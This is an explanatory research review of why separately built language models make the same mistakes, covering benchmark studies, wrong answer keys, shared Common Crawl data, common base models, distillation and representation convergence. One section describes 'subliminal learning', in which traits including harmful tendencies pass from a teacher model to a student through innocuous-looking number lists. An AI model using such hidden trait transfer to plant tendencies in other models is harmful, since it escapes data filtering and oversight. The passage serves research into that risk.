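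The rate was above chance for 97.5 percent of the pairs on HELM and for all of the roughly 60,000 pairs on Hugging Face, so a few closely related models can't account for the averages. The averages include some pairs from the same developer, but the study's regression gives almost the same rates for two models of average accuracy from different companies, about 60 percent on HELM and 40 percent on Hugging Face.

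Some pairs of models made nearly identical errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on about 3,100 of the HELM questions, and they gave different wrong answers on only about four of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two models. A customer who used one to check the other would have caught almost none of these shared errors.

The 33 percent chance rate assumes that a model is equally likely to pick any wrong option. Ding points out that models may favor options in certain positions, so two models that both tend to choose the first option when unsure will match more than a third of the time. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) provides a check, using three models' answers to 1,500 questions about images. When two of the models were both wrong, they chose the same option 64 to 74 percent of the time.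 The rate fell to 26 or 27 percent when the researchers shuffled the answers, so that one model's answer to a question was compared with another model's answer to a different question. Shuffling preserves any preference for a position, so position preferences explain little of the agreement, at least for these three models.

### More capable models

Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and used CAPA to compare each model with models from other developers in the same group. The pattern held on both question sets and within individual subject categories. Kim and colleagues found the same trend with their simpler measure, even among models with different developers and designs.

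CAPA depends partly on how confident the models are, and the trend was stronger among models further trained to follow instructions. If that training also makes models put more probability on their first choice, confidence could explain some of the trend. It can't explain all of it, because Kim and colleagues also found the trend using a measure that doesn't take confidence into account.

Better models may also choose the same wrong answers because they can rule out the absurd ones. Suppose a question has three wrong options, and two models recognize one of them as absurd. If both models err and choose at random between the other two, they will match half the time instead of a third of the time. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to being right and that more accurate models may prefer them.

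### Models from 2026

The models in those two studies are now old, but newer ones also tend to err on the same questions. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models from nine families, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For pairs from different families, the average error correlation was 0.46 on a mix of four easier benchmarks and 0.38 on a harder one. The correlation was only slightly higher for pairs from the same family. Gorbett and colleagues found a lower average, 0.25, when 15 open models judged whether claims were true.

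*FinGREAT* (2026) includes two of the strongest models from late 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, in a test of classifying financial passages. Each model got 35 of 483 passages wrong, and 27 of those passages were the same. If their errors had been independent, they would have shared only two or three. The error correlation was about 0.75, which is high for models from rival companies. But this is one task with few errors, some of the passages may be ambiguous, and the count doesn't show whether the models gave the same wrong label.

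*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. This figure is probably the share of wrong answers that went to the most popular wrong option on each question, which would make it higher than the share of pairs of failing models that chose the same option. If eight of ten failing models choose one wrong option and two choose another, the most popular option gets 80 percent of the wrong answers, but only 64 percent of pairs match.

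A majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the Colombian law questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. A vote that includes weak models won't always beat the best one, but this vote would have been right on about 98 percent of the questions if the models had kept their individual accuracies and made their mistakes independently.

All 15 models failed together on only five of the 305 questions, and all 44 models in the financial test failed together on only two passages. These low counts are weak evidence that models rarely share mistakes, because when models choose from a short list of options, at least one will often be right by luck. Fifteen models guessing at random among four options would all be wrong only 1.3 percent of the time. Lucky guesses are much rarer when models have to write out an answer. Chen found that 67 models from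 21 providers all failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent. On a set of graduate-level science questions, all the models tested missed the same 12.7 percent when they had to write the answer instead of choosing from options.

### Wrong answer keys

If a benchmark's answer key is wrong on a question, every model that gives the right answer is marked wrong, and those models appear to have made the same mistake. These false errors make up a larger share of the total as models improve, because the models make fewer real errors while the errors in the key remain.

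The table shows how large this effect can be when two models answer 1,000 four-option questions, 30 of which have the wrong answer marked as correct. The models' real errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options.

| Real accuracy of each model | Questions on which both are marked wrong | Same "wrong" answer |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 178 | 36% |
| 80% | 65 | 50% |
| 95% | 31 | 89% |

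The models have only their correct answers in common, yet their apparent agreement on wrong answers rises from 36 to 89 percent as they become more accurate. A small share of incorrect answer keys could therefore produce much of the trend that both Goel and colleagues and Kim and colleagues found.

Wrong answer keys seem common enough to matter. In the test with questions about images, all usable answers to 134 of the 1,500 questions agreed on the same option, which differed from the key. The researchers flag these keys for people to check. *From Small to Large* (2026) lists 107 medical questions that all twelve of its models missed. One refers to a figure that the dataset doesn't contain. In another, every model chose to assess the patient and call for help, but the answer in the key is to check the pulse. No independent clinician had reviewed these questions, so the study describes them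 as needing review, not as confirmed mistakes.

Grading can cause the same problem. Liu examined six science questions on which four models all gave the same answer and were marked wrong. In two cases the answer was correct but in the wrong format, such as "1, 2, and 4" instead of "1, 2, 4". In a third, all four models gave an energy as 1,900 kilojoules per mole, while the answer key gave the same quantity per gram. Liu counts this third case as a real shared error because all the models followed the same convention, but a chemist might not call it a mistake.

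Experts had reviewed the Colombian law questions over several rounds, which makes errors in the answer key less likely. Even so, of the five questions that every model got wrong, one depended on a document the models weren't given, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a point on which legal scholars disagree. The other two look more like a real shared weakness. The correct option was "both" in one and "none" in the other, and the models tended to choose a specific, plausible answer instead.

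When every model disagrees with a benchmark's answer key, the key may be wrong or the models may share a misconception. A benchmark auditor will suspect the key and a monoculture researcher will suspect the models, but the models' answers alone can't show which is wrong, so a person has to work out the right answer independently.

### Forecasts and estimates

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports an even higher correlation for forecasts. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probability of "yes" for 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had since been resolved. Spiro calculated each error by subtracting the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) from the forecast. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77.

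Much of this correlation may come from the outcomes. Suppose two people forecast a series of coin flips, each giving heads a probability close to 50 percent, with small independent variations of about 10 percentage points. Both forecasts are about 50 points too low when the coin lands heads and about 50 points too high when it lands tails. Their errors correlate at 0.96, although neither forecaster has done anything wrong and they share no bias.

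Spiro compares the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3 according to earlier research. A fair comparison would need individual people's forecasts on the same 568 questions, with errors calculated in the same way. The average errors are better evidence of a shared flaw. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points, and luck in how the events turned out would typically shift these averages by only about two points.

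Questions with a fixed numerical answer avoid the problem of random outcomes. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) gave 15 open models 529 Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up or calculate exactly. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate ten times too high has an error of +1 and one ten times too low has an error of −1. Each model answered each question about 350 times, which let them separate a model's typical error on a question from the random variation between its answers.

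All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, which shifted their estimates toward roughly a million. After the researchers corrected for this tendency, the typical errors of two models on the same question still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69, depending on the method. On a second set of 500 questions from Science Olympiad competitions, the correlation was 0.58.

This is some of the best evidence that models share errors, because each error is either too high or too low. Hard questions make models' estimates less accurate, but difficulty alone doesn't explain why the estimates would all be too high or all too low. If each model were equally likely to err in either direction, independently of the others, the correlation between their errors would be zero however hard the questions were.

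A wrong answer in the key would push every model's error in the same direction, so Fortuna and Bertalanič audited the key and flagged 5.5 percent of the questions as possibly wrong. Removing those questions changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3 percent, so wrong answers in the key were not the main cause of the shared errors. Other possible explanations include similar training text and questions whose wording would mislead anyone. The models had only 3 to 72 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to the strongest current models.

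### Hard questions

Models can also fail together because some questions are hard for any model. Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, a working paper covering 395 models and 27,842 questions, concludes that this explains most joint failure. The median CAPA score for pairs of models was 0.498. After an adjustment for difficulty, the median correlation was −0.018, or practically zero. (The two numbers are on different scales, so the drop between them doesn't measure the effect of difficulty exactly.)

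The adjustment uses item response theory, a method developed for analyzing exams. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question, then uses them to predict how likely each model is to answer each question correctly. Zinner's version also estimates how sharply each question separates strong models from weak ones. The residual is the difference between the actual result and the prediction. If two models' residuals are positively correlated, the models fail together more often than ability and difficulty can explain.

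Like the earlier experiment with random forests, this method has the weakness of estimating difficulty from the models' own failures. If every model has learned the same false fact, the method simply counts the question about it as hard. It would also rate the car wash question as hard, although most people would presumably find it easy.

Simple arithmetic also pushes the average residual correlation toward zero. In the standard version of the method, the difficulty of a question is set so that the predicted number of correct answers matches the actual number. The residuals on each question then add up to zero, so if some models did better than predicted, others must have done worse. If the residuals vary about equally from model to model, it follows that:

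average residual correlation among *m* models ≈ −1 ÷ (*m* − 1)

This is −0.11 for ten models and just below zero for several hundred, regardless of what the models have in common. A median close to zero in a large study is therefore weak evidence that models fail independently. The method is better at showing which pairs of models are more alike than others.

Zinner also tested ten models on 1,500 new questions and, after adjusting for question difficulty, found a small positive dependence of 0.068 between models from different families. This supports the idea that something besides difficulty links the models' results, but it doesn't show how much of that link the adjustment removed.

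Jo and colleagues, who ran the random forest experiment, found the same problem with language models. On the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used, adding question difficulty to the baseline substantially shrank the correlations between models and made some slightly negative. When the researchers tested only OpenAI's models on HELM, they found almost no excess correlation, but the excess reappeared as they added models from other companies.

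Comparing models from more companies can't reveal a flaw that all the models share, because no model answers correctly to show that the question was answerable. Jo and colleagues therefore reach no conclusion about HELM, whose models may all be too similar. On the more varied Hugging Face leaderboard, they found two clusters of models that couldn't be explained by accuracy or by skill in particular subjects. The models mostly clustered by who had built them and what they were built from, which Jo and colleagues take as evidence of some monoculture.

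Difficulty also doesn't fully explain why two models choose the same wrong option, since they could both get a hard question wrong but choose different answers. To account for this, Jo and colleagues gave every answer option its own difficulty, so a wrong option that most models choose counts as hard to reject. But models could choose the same wrong option because it would fool anyone or because they learned the same misconception. Comparing their answers with those of people who got the question wrong could help distinguish these explanations. If most of those people chose the same option as the models, the question is probably misleading. If they chose other options, the models probably share a misconception that people don't.

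Estimating difficulty from people's answers avoids the circularity. *HumanVQA* (2026) did this for questions about images and found 518 that at least 85 percent of people answered correctly. Eleven strong models all solved 261 of these, and only two were missed by nine or more models. Between one and eight models missed each of the other 255, but the models that failed usually varied from question to question. So mistakes shared by nearly all models seem to be rare on questions that are easy for people, and the car wash question is an exception.

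That result doesn't show that the models' errors are independent, because two models could still share many errors while other models get those questions right. The commercial prediction services' errors partly overlapped in this way even on photographs that people labeled consistently. Goel and colleagues also doubt that difficulty explains the capability trend they found, since models' mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions.

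These tests suggest that figures such as 60 percent agreement or a correlation of 0.77 overstate how many flaws the models share, but some overlap remains. The Fermi estimates are the hardest result to dismiss, because their errors can be measured as too high or too low against a checked answer key.

### Similar writing

Models from different developers also give similar answers to questions with no right answer, which is a concern for anyone who wants a variety of ideas. According to Kim and colleagues, Wenger and Kenett (2025) found that on creative tasks, different models' responses were much more alike than different people's. Jiang and colleagues (2025) found a similar convergence in open-ended answers and called it the "Artificial Hivemind". Tieman and Markou used prompts from that work to compare 38 models from 20 providers. The models' answers were close in meaning for all 703 pairs,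 and two models from different companies built jokes around the same pun about peanuts. But among equally capable models, pairs whose open-ended answers were closer in meaning were not clearly more likely to share wrong answers on ten benchmarks.

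## Why do separately built models share errors?

Developers rarely publish their models' training data, so research on why models share errors mostly uses open datasets and open models. Researchers have measured how much text the datasets share and how much more often related models make the same mistakes. There is still little direct evidence on whether the shared text causes the shared mistakes.

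### One crawl, many datasets

Much of the training text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes monthly snapshots of part of the web. It finds pages by starting from a list of addresses first crowdsourced in 2008. Developers mix their data differently, but most include a web crawl that at least partly overlaps with Common Crawl, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). *Common Corpus* (2025) traces the practice to OpenAI's GPT-3, whose sources included 45 terabytes of compressed Common Crawl data and digitized books. Nearly all language models since then have used the same basic approach.

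Most of what Common Crawl collects is of little use for training, such as three-word sentences and leftover page code. According to *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024), dataset builders clean it by extracting the text, applying simple rules (such as dropping very short pages), removing duplicates, and often using a trained classifier to keep the pages that look best. All seven of the large open datasets in that study come from Common Crawl. Common Crawl's list of derived datasets includes C4 from Google, CCNet from Meta, FineWeb from Hugging Face, and RefinedWeb, which the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi made for its Falcon models.

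The filters differ, but several favor the same kind of page. CCNet scores pages using small language models trained on Wikipedia. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) explains that RedPajama, another open dataset, uses a classifier to find pages of Wikipedia's quality. The team that built the DCLM dataset chose its classifier because models trained on the filtered data scored higher on standard tests. If every team tunes its filter on the same tests, the datasets could become similar in content even where they share no documents, though nobody seems to have measured this.

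### How much text the datasets share

*Zyda-2* (Tokpanov, Glorioso and colleagues, 2024) merged four large English datasets, all derived mostly from Common Crawl. Removing near-duplicates cut the total by about 11 percent, from 7.4 to 6.6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). This reduction understates the overlap because one copy of each shared document remains. If two datasets of equal size share half their documents, removing duplicates shrinks the total by only a quarter.

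The overlap is larger in languages with less text online. In *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, Alrashed and Orabona (2025) merged five to seven web datasets for each of three languages.

| Language | Tokens before removing duplicates | Tokens after | Share of remaining tokens found in at least two datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 301 billion | 178 billion | 30% |
| Turkish | 307 billion | 168 billion | 33% |
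| Hindi | 130 billion | 76 billion | 36% |

A single overlap figure can mislead when one dataset is much bigger than the other. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) compared two datasets in the data for a Tamil language model and found that 58 percent of C4's Tamil text had near-duplicates in CulturaX, but only 7 percent of CulturaX had near-duplicates in C4. The training data of a model trained on CulturaX would therefore include most of what a C4 model was trained on, but not the other way around.

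The overlap between datasets from the same crawl can be large or very small. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found that half of RedPajama's unique documents came from C4. But C4's documents made up only 0.04 percent of mC4-en, a dataset about ten times as large that Google built from a larger set of the same crawl data. If mC4-en had contained all of C4, the figure would have been about 10 percent. Some shared pages may have gone unmatched because the two pipelines extracted their text slightly differently.

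An unusual filter can also reduce a dataset's overlap with others. When Alrashed and Orabona merged the Arabic datasets, 94 percent of the documents in ArabicWeb24 survived deduplication, compared with 56 percent for FineWeb-2, although both draw on Common Crawl. (Their method keeps the first copy it finds, so processing order may explain part of the gap.) They recommend training on documents that at least two datasets kept, treating each filter's selection as independent evidence of quality. Their benchmark results were good. But filters that start from the same crawl and favor similar pages are not independent, and if many developers took this advice, their training data would become more alike.

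These figures describe open datasets. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose enough about their training text for outsiders to calculate how much of it their models share.

### How a falsehood reaches several models

The best-documented example of a shared falsehood is the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which sounds technical but means nothing. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traced it to two papers from the 1950s. The digitization software read across two columns and joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the other. The phrase appeared in Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, probably through a translation error, since the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

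Snoswell and his colleagues gave language models snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense phrase, while the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 also produced it, so models from two rival companies shared the error. The researchers compared what is known about each model's training data and identified Common Crawl as the most likely source.

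That inference is reasonable, but nobody has tested it by retraining one of these models without the offending pages to see whether the phrase disappears. The later models may also have picked up the phrase elsewhere, because it had appeared in 22 papers by April 2025. If researchers use a chatbot to help write a paper and don't notice the phrase, it goes back onto the web, where the next crawl can collect it.

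A language model learns to predict the next word, so how often a claim appears in its training text matters more than whether the claim is true. Suppose a model repeats whichever version of a claim is more common in its training data, and 70 percent of web pages on some topic get the claim wrong. If a developer's dataset contains 101 random pages on the topic, the chance that its model repeats the mistake is over 99.9 percent. The chance is the same for a rival whose dataset contains 101 different random pages.

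Models are less likely to share a mistake about an obscure topic. If each dataset has only three pages on the topic, each model has a 78 percent chance of repeating the mistake, and two models trained on different pages will disagree about a third of the time. Two models can share a popular misconception even if their datasets have no pages in common, so overlap between documents should matter most for facts that few pages mention.

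*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) illustrates how hard it is to identify the cause of shared errors. Language models from four companies answered questions about the features of 300 writing systems, such as whether a script represents sounds and which direction it runs. The models tended to over- and underestimate the same features. The researchers infer that the cause is the models' training text, because quirks in each company's design or training would have produced different patterns of error. This argument makes company-specific causes unlikely, but the shared errors could also come from similarities in how the models were trained to answer questions, or from the models interpreting the questions in the same way.

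### How a gap reaches several models

Models can also share an error because all of their training data lacks the correct information. Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026), in *RefinedGAW*, processed 26 crawls of German university websites. They searched for the German documents in three large datasets, two of them built from Common Crawl, and found no near-duplicate for 88 percent. About 60 percent of the German web pages in their collection were academic research, and 1 percent were mostly marketing. In the German part of FineWeb2, 3 percent were academic research and 35 percent were mostly marketing.

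A model trained on all three large datasets would still have missed most of these pages. But it might have learned the same facts from journals, books or other websites, so the figure measures missing documents rather than missing knowledge.

Filters also create gaps in training data. Alrashed and Orabona note that the rules used to build C4 reject lines without English-style closing punctuation, and that another common set of rules requires text to contain common English words. Such rules can remove good text in other languages, and every developer that applies them to the same crawl will lose mostly the same pages.

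A shared gap in training data is enough to make several models fail on the same question, but it doesn't explain why they would all give the same wrong answer. They would also have to fill the gap in the same way, perhaps because they learned similar associations from the text they were trained on.

If models had the same gaps in knowledge, they should get whole groups of related questions right or wrong together. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for such groups in the answers of 24 models. After overall skill, the strongest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters in one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Ali then rotated the answer options and counted a question as correct only if a model got it right in every rotation. The remaining pattern was barely statistically significant and was linked to that model and to two pairs of near-identical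 models.

This is evidence against large shared gaps, at least on the questions Ali used. It provides little evidence about isolated misconceptions, because a false belief that affects only one question in a test doesn't create a group of questions to detect.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have pretrained language models on separate collections of text and compared their errors question by question, so there is no direct causal evidence that overlapping pretraining corpora make language models share mistakes. The earlier experiments with loan, census and law student records do suggest that sharing data matters, but they used small models trained on tabular data.

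A good test would be to train three pairs of models, all with the same design and size. The first pair would learn from the same documents, the second from different documents in the same crawl, and the third from sources with as little in common as possible, such as a web crawl and a library of books. If the second pair shared almost as many errors as the first, the main cause would be something other than overlap between documents, perhaps beliefs that are common across the web, which a developer couldn't avoid by crawling the web again.

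Dataset builders already do part of this work. Alrashed and Orabona trained language models on different Arabic datasets to see which dataset was best, and Tokpanov and colleagues made similar comparisons in English. Both teams report the models' scores but not which questions each model got wrong. Publishing each model's answers would be an easy first step.

It would only be a start, because the models in these comparisons are usually small. Tokpanov and colleagues point out that small models trained on little text do no better than chance on MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, so most of their errors on it would be guesses. To get a clearer signal, they took a larger model already trained on about 3 trillion tokens and trained copies on 40 billion more from each dataset. That works for comparing datasets, but it can't explain why separately built models share errors, because all the copies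 start from the same base model. A convincing test needs at least two full-scale training runs, which is probably why nobody has done it.

### Common ancestors

Shared base models are easier to study than shared training text, because developers of open models often state which base model they used. A large company releases a base model, and other people fine-tune it, add new abilities or combine it with other models. The resulting models may have different names and owners but share most of the training that produced their parameters. Meta's Llama 3.2 model with vision, for example, is based on a text-only Llama model. Kim and colleagues found that when it and Llama 3.1 70B both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 97 percent of the time.

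Kim and colleagues also ran a regression across many pairs of models to estimate how much each shared trait adds to agreement when both models are wrong, holding the other traits fixed. The last row of the table combines the regression's three accuracy terms.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Two models of average accuracy with no listed trait in common | 39.8% | 60.2% |
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
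| Same architecture | +7.6 points | No data |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.6 points |

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, two models from different companies and with different architectures agree 27 points more often than they would by chance. Sharing both a company and an architecture adds about 14 points, so these two traits explain less than half of the agreement above chance. On HELM, sharing a company matters much less than accuracy. In the study's résumé test, the effect of sharing a company was too small to distinguish from zero.

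The effect of architecture, meaning the network's design, such as how many layers it has and how they connect, is hard to isolate. Models with the same architecture are often fine-tuned from the same base model, so the 7.6 points probably reflect that shared origin as well as the design. Some pairs that look unrelated may also have a hidden connection, which would make relationships between models seem less important than they are. The Google and Writer models with nearly identical errors might be such a pair.

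A more recent comparison also suggests that ancestry only partly explains shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues trained probes to read from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. Most of the error correlation remained when the models came from different families. The average fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across families for one kind of probe, and from 0.42 to 0.35 for another.

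The difference hardly affected how often two models accepted the same false claim. With the first kind of probe, pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8 percent of false claims, and pairs from different families both accepted 8.9 percent. With the second, the rates were 8.4 percent within families and 8.9 percent across them. How often both models accept a false claim depends on each model's own error rate as well as on the correlation between their errors. If two models each accept 10 percent of false claims, lowering their error correlation by 0.1 reduces the share they both accept by only 0.9 percentage points. The rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent, so the choice of models mattered far more than whether they belonged to the same family.

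### Traits that pass through unrelated data

When two models share a base model, one can also influence the other through text that shows no sign of the influence. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a copy of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls, and had it generate lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained more than numbers and fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on the rest. When asked for its favorite animal, the second copy chose the owl more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent before the fine-tuning.

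The effect generally disappeared when the model that produced the numbers (the teacher) and the model trained on them (the student) had different base models. This suggests that the lists carry traces of how the teacher's parameters changed, rather than a message about owls that any reader could decode. Only a model with nearly the same parameters responds to those traces in the same way.

Cloud and colleagues also gave a mathematical argument, which is short in its simplest form. Suppose that the teacher and student start with identical parameters, and that training the teacher changes them by a small amount Δ. The student then takes one small training step to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's on any set of inputs. If the training minimizes squared error, the student's parameters change by approximately η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ, where η is the size of the step and *J* describes how the outputs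 respond to small changes in the parameters. Multiplying this change by Δ shows whether the student moves in the teacher's direction:

Δᵀ(η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = η‖*J*Δ‖² ≥ 0

The result is never negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. It moves toward the teacher whenever Δ has affected the teacher's outputs on those inputs, even if the inputs are about numbers and Δ came from training related to owls. If the student has a different base model, its outputs respond differently to changes in its parameters, so the guarantee no longer holds. The argument covers only one small step, and real fine-tuning involves many.

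The experiments on subliminal learning in language models tested preferences and harmful tendencies, so it is a conjecture that factual errors spread the same way. If they do, a developer who fine-tunes one model on text from another with the same base could transfer the second model's mistakes, even after removing every false statement from the text. But subliminal learning is a poor explanation for errors shared by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, because as far as outsiders know, those models don't have the same base.

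### Learning from a rival's answers

Ordinary distillation does not require a common base model, because the student learns from the content of the teacher's answers. If an answer is wrong, the student learns the mistake as if it were correct. A student that copies its teacher's result on 30 percent of questions, and otherwise errs independently at the same rate, will have an error correlation of 0.3 with the teacher, even if the two models differ in architecture and pretraining text.

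In 2025, DeepSeek openly fine-tuned versions of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen on answers from its own R1 model. The resulting models could inherit errors from both their base models and R1. A family tree that records only base models would omit the link to R1.

Other distillation may be secret. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, September 2026) reported that three US security agencies had that month accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026) reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing products.

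Sources disagree about how much distillation matters. An unnamed US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers described it as one factor among several.

That dispute is about capability, and neither report measures shared errors. If distillation were an important cause of shared errors, a Chinese model should share more errors with the American model it allegedly learned from than with other American models of similar accuracy. Researchers could check this using public benchmark results. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers to keep distillation within a company from distorting their results, but distillation between companies could still have affected them.

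Distillation is a less natural explanation for errors that the leading American companies' models share. Those companies might still train on one another's outputs by accident, since people post a lot of chatbot output online and web crawls collect it. How much this contributes to shared errors is unknown.

### Would a different architecture help?

Nearly all well-known language models are transformers, which process a passage by comparing each token with the earlier ones. Spiro suggests that this shared design, overlapping training text, and similar training on human feedback may explain why the models make similar forecasting errors, but didn't test any of the three.

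Goel and colleagues ran a small preliminary test with Mamba, an alternative to the transformer that reads a passage in order and keeps a running summary of it. They compared a Falcon Mamba model with a Falcon transformer, and both with transformers from Meta (Llama) and Mistral. All the models had about 7 or 8 billion parameters and roughly similar accuracy. The table shows their similarity on CAPA, where 0 is the level expected by chance. Where two figures appear, the first is for Llama and the second for Mistral.

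| Pair | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.062 | 0.111 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama or Mistral | 0.042, 0.024 | 0.173, 0.158 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama or Mistral | 0.017, 0.011 | 0.067, 0.058 |

The two Falcon models were the most similar pair of base models, despite their different architectures. Goel and colleagues conclude that architecture may matter less than training data and fine-tuning, and that changing the architecture may not be enough to make models more diverse.

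The figures for instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow instructions, don't fit this conclusion as well. The Falcon transformer was more similar to other developers' transformers than to Falcon's own Mamba model. In every comparison with Llama or Mistral, using Mamba instead of a transformer cut the similarity by more than half, though never to zero. Because each column has only one Mamba model, the figures can't show how much of this difference comes from the architecture rather than from other features of that model.

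Instruction tuning had a large effect of its own, and every pair of models in the table was more similar after it. Goel and colleagues think developers may use similar instruction datasets, but they did not compare them. They call establishing causation an open problem, because it would require a way to make a model less similar to others without making it worse.

### Convergence without sharing

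Models might also resemble one another without sharing data, ancestors or designs, because they are all learning about the same world. Huh and colleagues (2024) call this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea that what we see is a shadow of an underlying reality. They propose that as models become more capable, their representations (the numbers a network computes internally for an input) converge on a common statistical model of the world, even if some models learn from text and others from images.

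Researchers can test this by comparing which inputs each model treats as similar. They give two models the same 1,000 items, find the ten items that each model places closest to a given item, and count how many appear on both lists. If the lists share four items on average, the score is 0.4. Huh and colleagues found that better language models were more closely aligned with vision models. But the highest score between a language model and a vision model was about 0.16, and they left open whether that was a lot or a little.

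Researchers have suggested three reasons why separately built models develop similar representations: a model that has to do many tasks well has fewer workable representations to choose from, larger models are more likely to find a good one, and training tends to favor simple solutions.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that part of the apparent convergence comes from the measurements. Some similarity scores rise as networks get wider or deeper, even if the networks have nothing in common. To correct for this, they randomly shuffled the data so that items no longer matched across the two models, then recalculated the score. Any similarity that remains after shuffling is an artifact, so only similarity above that level counts as convergence.

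After this correction, most of the convergence disappeared on measures that compare the whole arrangement of items. The models still tended to agree on which items were neighbors, but not on how far apart the items were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a more modest "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge only on which items are neighbors. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that this contrast is hard to interpret, because the two kinds of measure differ both in scale and in what they compare.

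None of these studies measured shared errors. Kim and colleagues suggest that similar representations could cause the shared errors they found, but they did not test this. The closest evidence comes from Gorbett and colleagues, whose probes made errors at least as correlated across models as those in the models' written answers (0.28 compared with 0.25). So the overlap doesn't seem to arise only when models put their answers into words. But if the probes for different models were trained on the same labeled examples, that could account for some of the correlation.

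### Does convergence mean truth?

Capable models can agree without approaching the truth, because they learn from a record of the world, and that record can be wrong. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that convergence between models doesn't establish that they have found a single underlying reality. They may only have learned the same statistical structure from the data they were given.

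The mathematics in the original paper supports this more cautious reading. In an idealized setting, Huh and colleagues show that the similarity a model learns between two things, *a* and *b*, depends on how often they occur together:

similarity(*a*, *b*) = log[*P*(*a*, *b*) ÷ (*P*(*a*) × *P*(*b*))] + a constant

Here *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that the two occur together, and *P*(*a*) and *P*(*b*) are the probabilities that each occurs. Suppose that the Great Wall of China and visibility from space appear together in text 20 times as often as they would by chance. Any model that learns this relationship will place them close together. This holds whether the pages repeat or debunk the myth that astronauts can easily see the wall, because both kinds mention the two together.

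Two models can therefore have the same neighborhoods and still disagree about whether a statement is true. They can also agree on a myth if most of the pages from which they learned the association repeat it as fact. Models that share an error agree on something false, assuming the answer key is right.

The hypothesis could still be partly right. As models improve, they may agree more often because they are right more often, while their remaining errors become more alike. That would fit the finding by Goel and colleagues that more capable models make more similar mistakes. A simpler possible explanation for this finding is that developers have increasingly trained their models on similar data. Models trained on separate text could help distinguish these explanations. If their remaining errors also became more alike as they improved, shared documents could not fully explain the similarity.

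## What does agreement between models prove when their errors are correlated?

Shared errors, whatever their cause, make agreement between models weaker evidence that an answer is right. How much weaker depends on how often the models err on the same questions and how often they then give the same wrong answer.

### What a second model adds

The argument that there are many ways to be wrong works only if the models' errors are independent in both respects. The earlier example, in which two models each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, shows what each kind of independence contributes.

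If the models' errors are independent, both are right on 640 questions and both are wrong on 40. If each question also has 1,000 equally tempting wrong answers, the models will almost never match on those 40, so an answer they agree on is right 99.99 percent of the time. In the version with shared errors, both are right on 700 questions and both are wrong on 100, and they give the same wrong answer on 60 of those. They then agree on 760 questions and are right on 700 of them, or 92 percent. In general:

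chance that an agreed answer is right = (both right) ÷ (both right + both wrong with the same answer)

| | Wrong answers spread over 1,000 options | Same wrong answer 60% of the time | Always the same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors (both wrong on 40 questions) | 99.99% | 96.4% | 94.1% |
| Correlated errors (both wrong on 100 questions) | 99.99% | 92.1% | 87.5% |

How often models err together hardly matters when their wrong answers scatter widely. People who trust agreement have this situation in mind, and it fits random arithmetic slips fairly well. The last column applies to yes-or-no questions, where two wrong answers always match.

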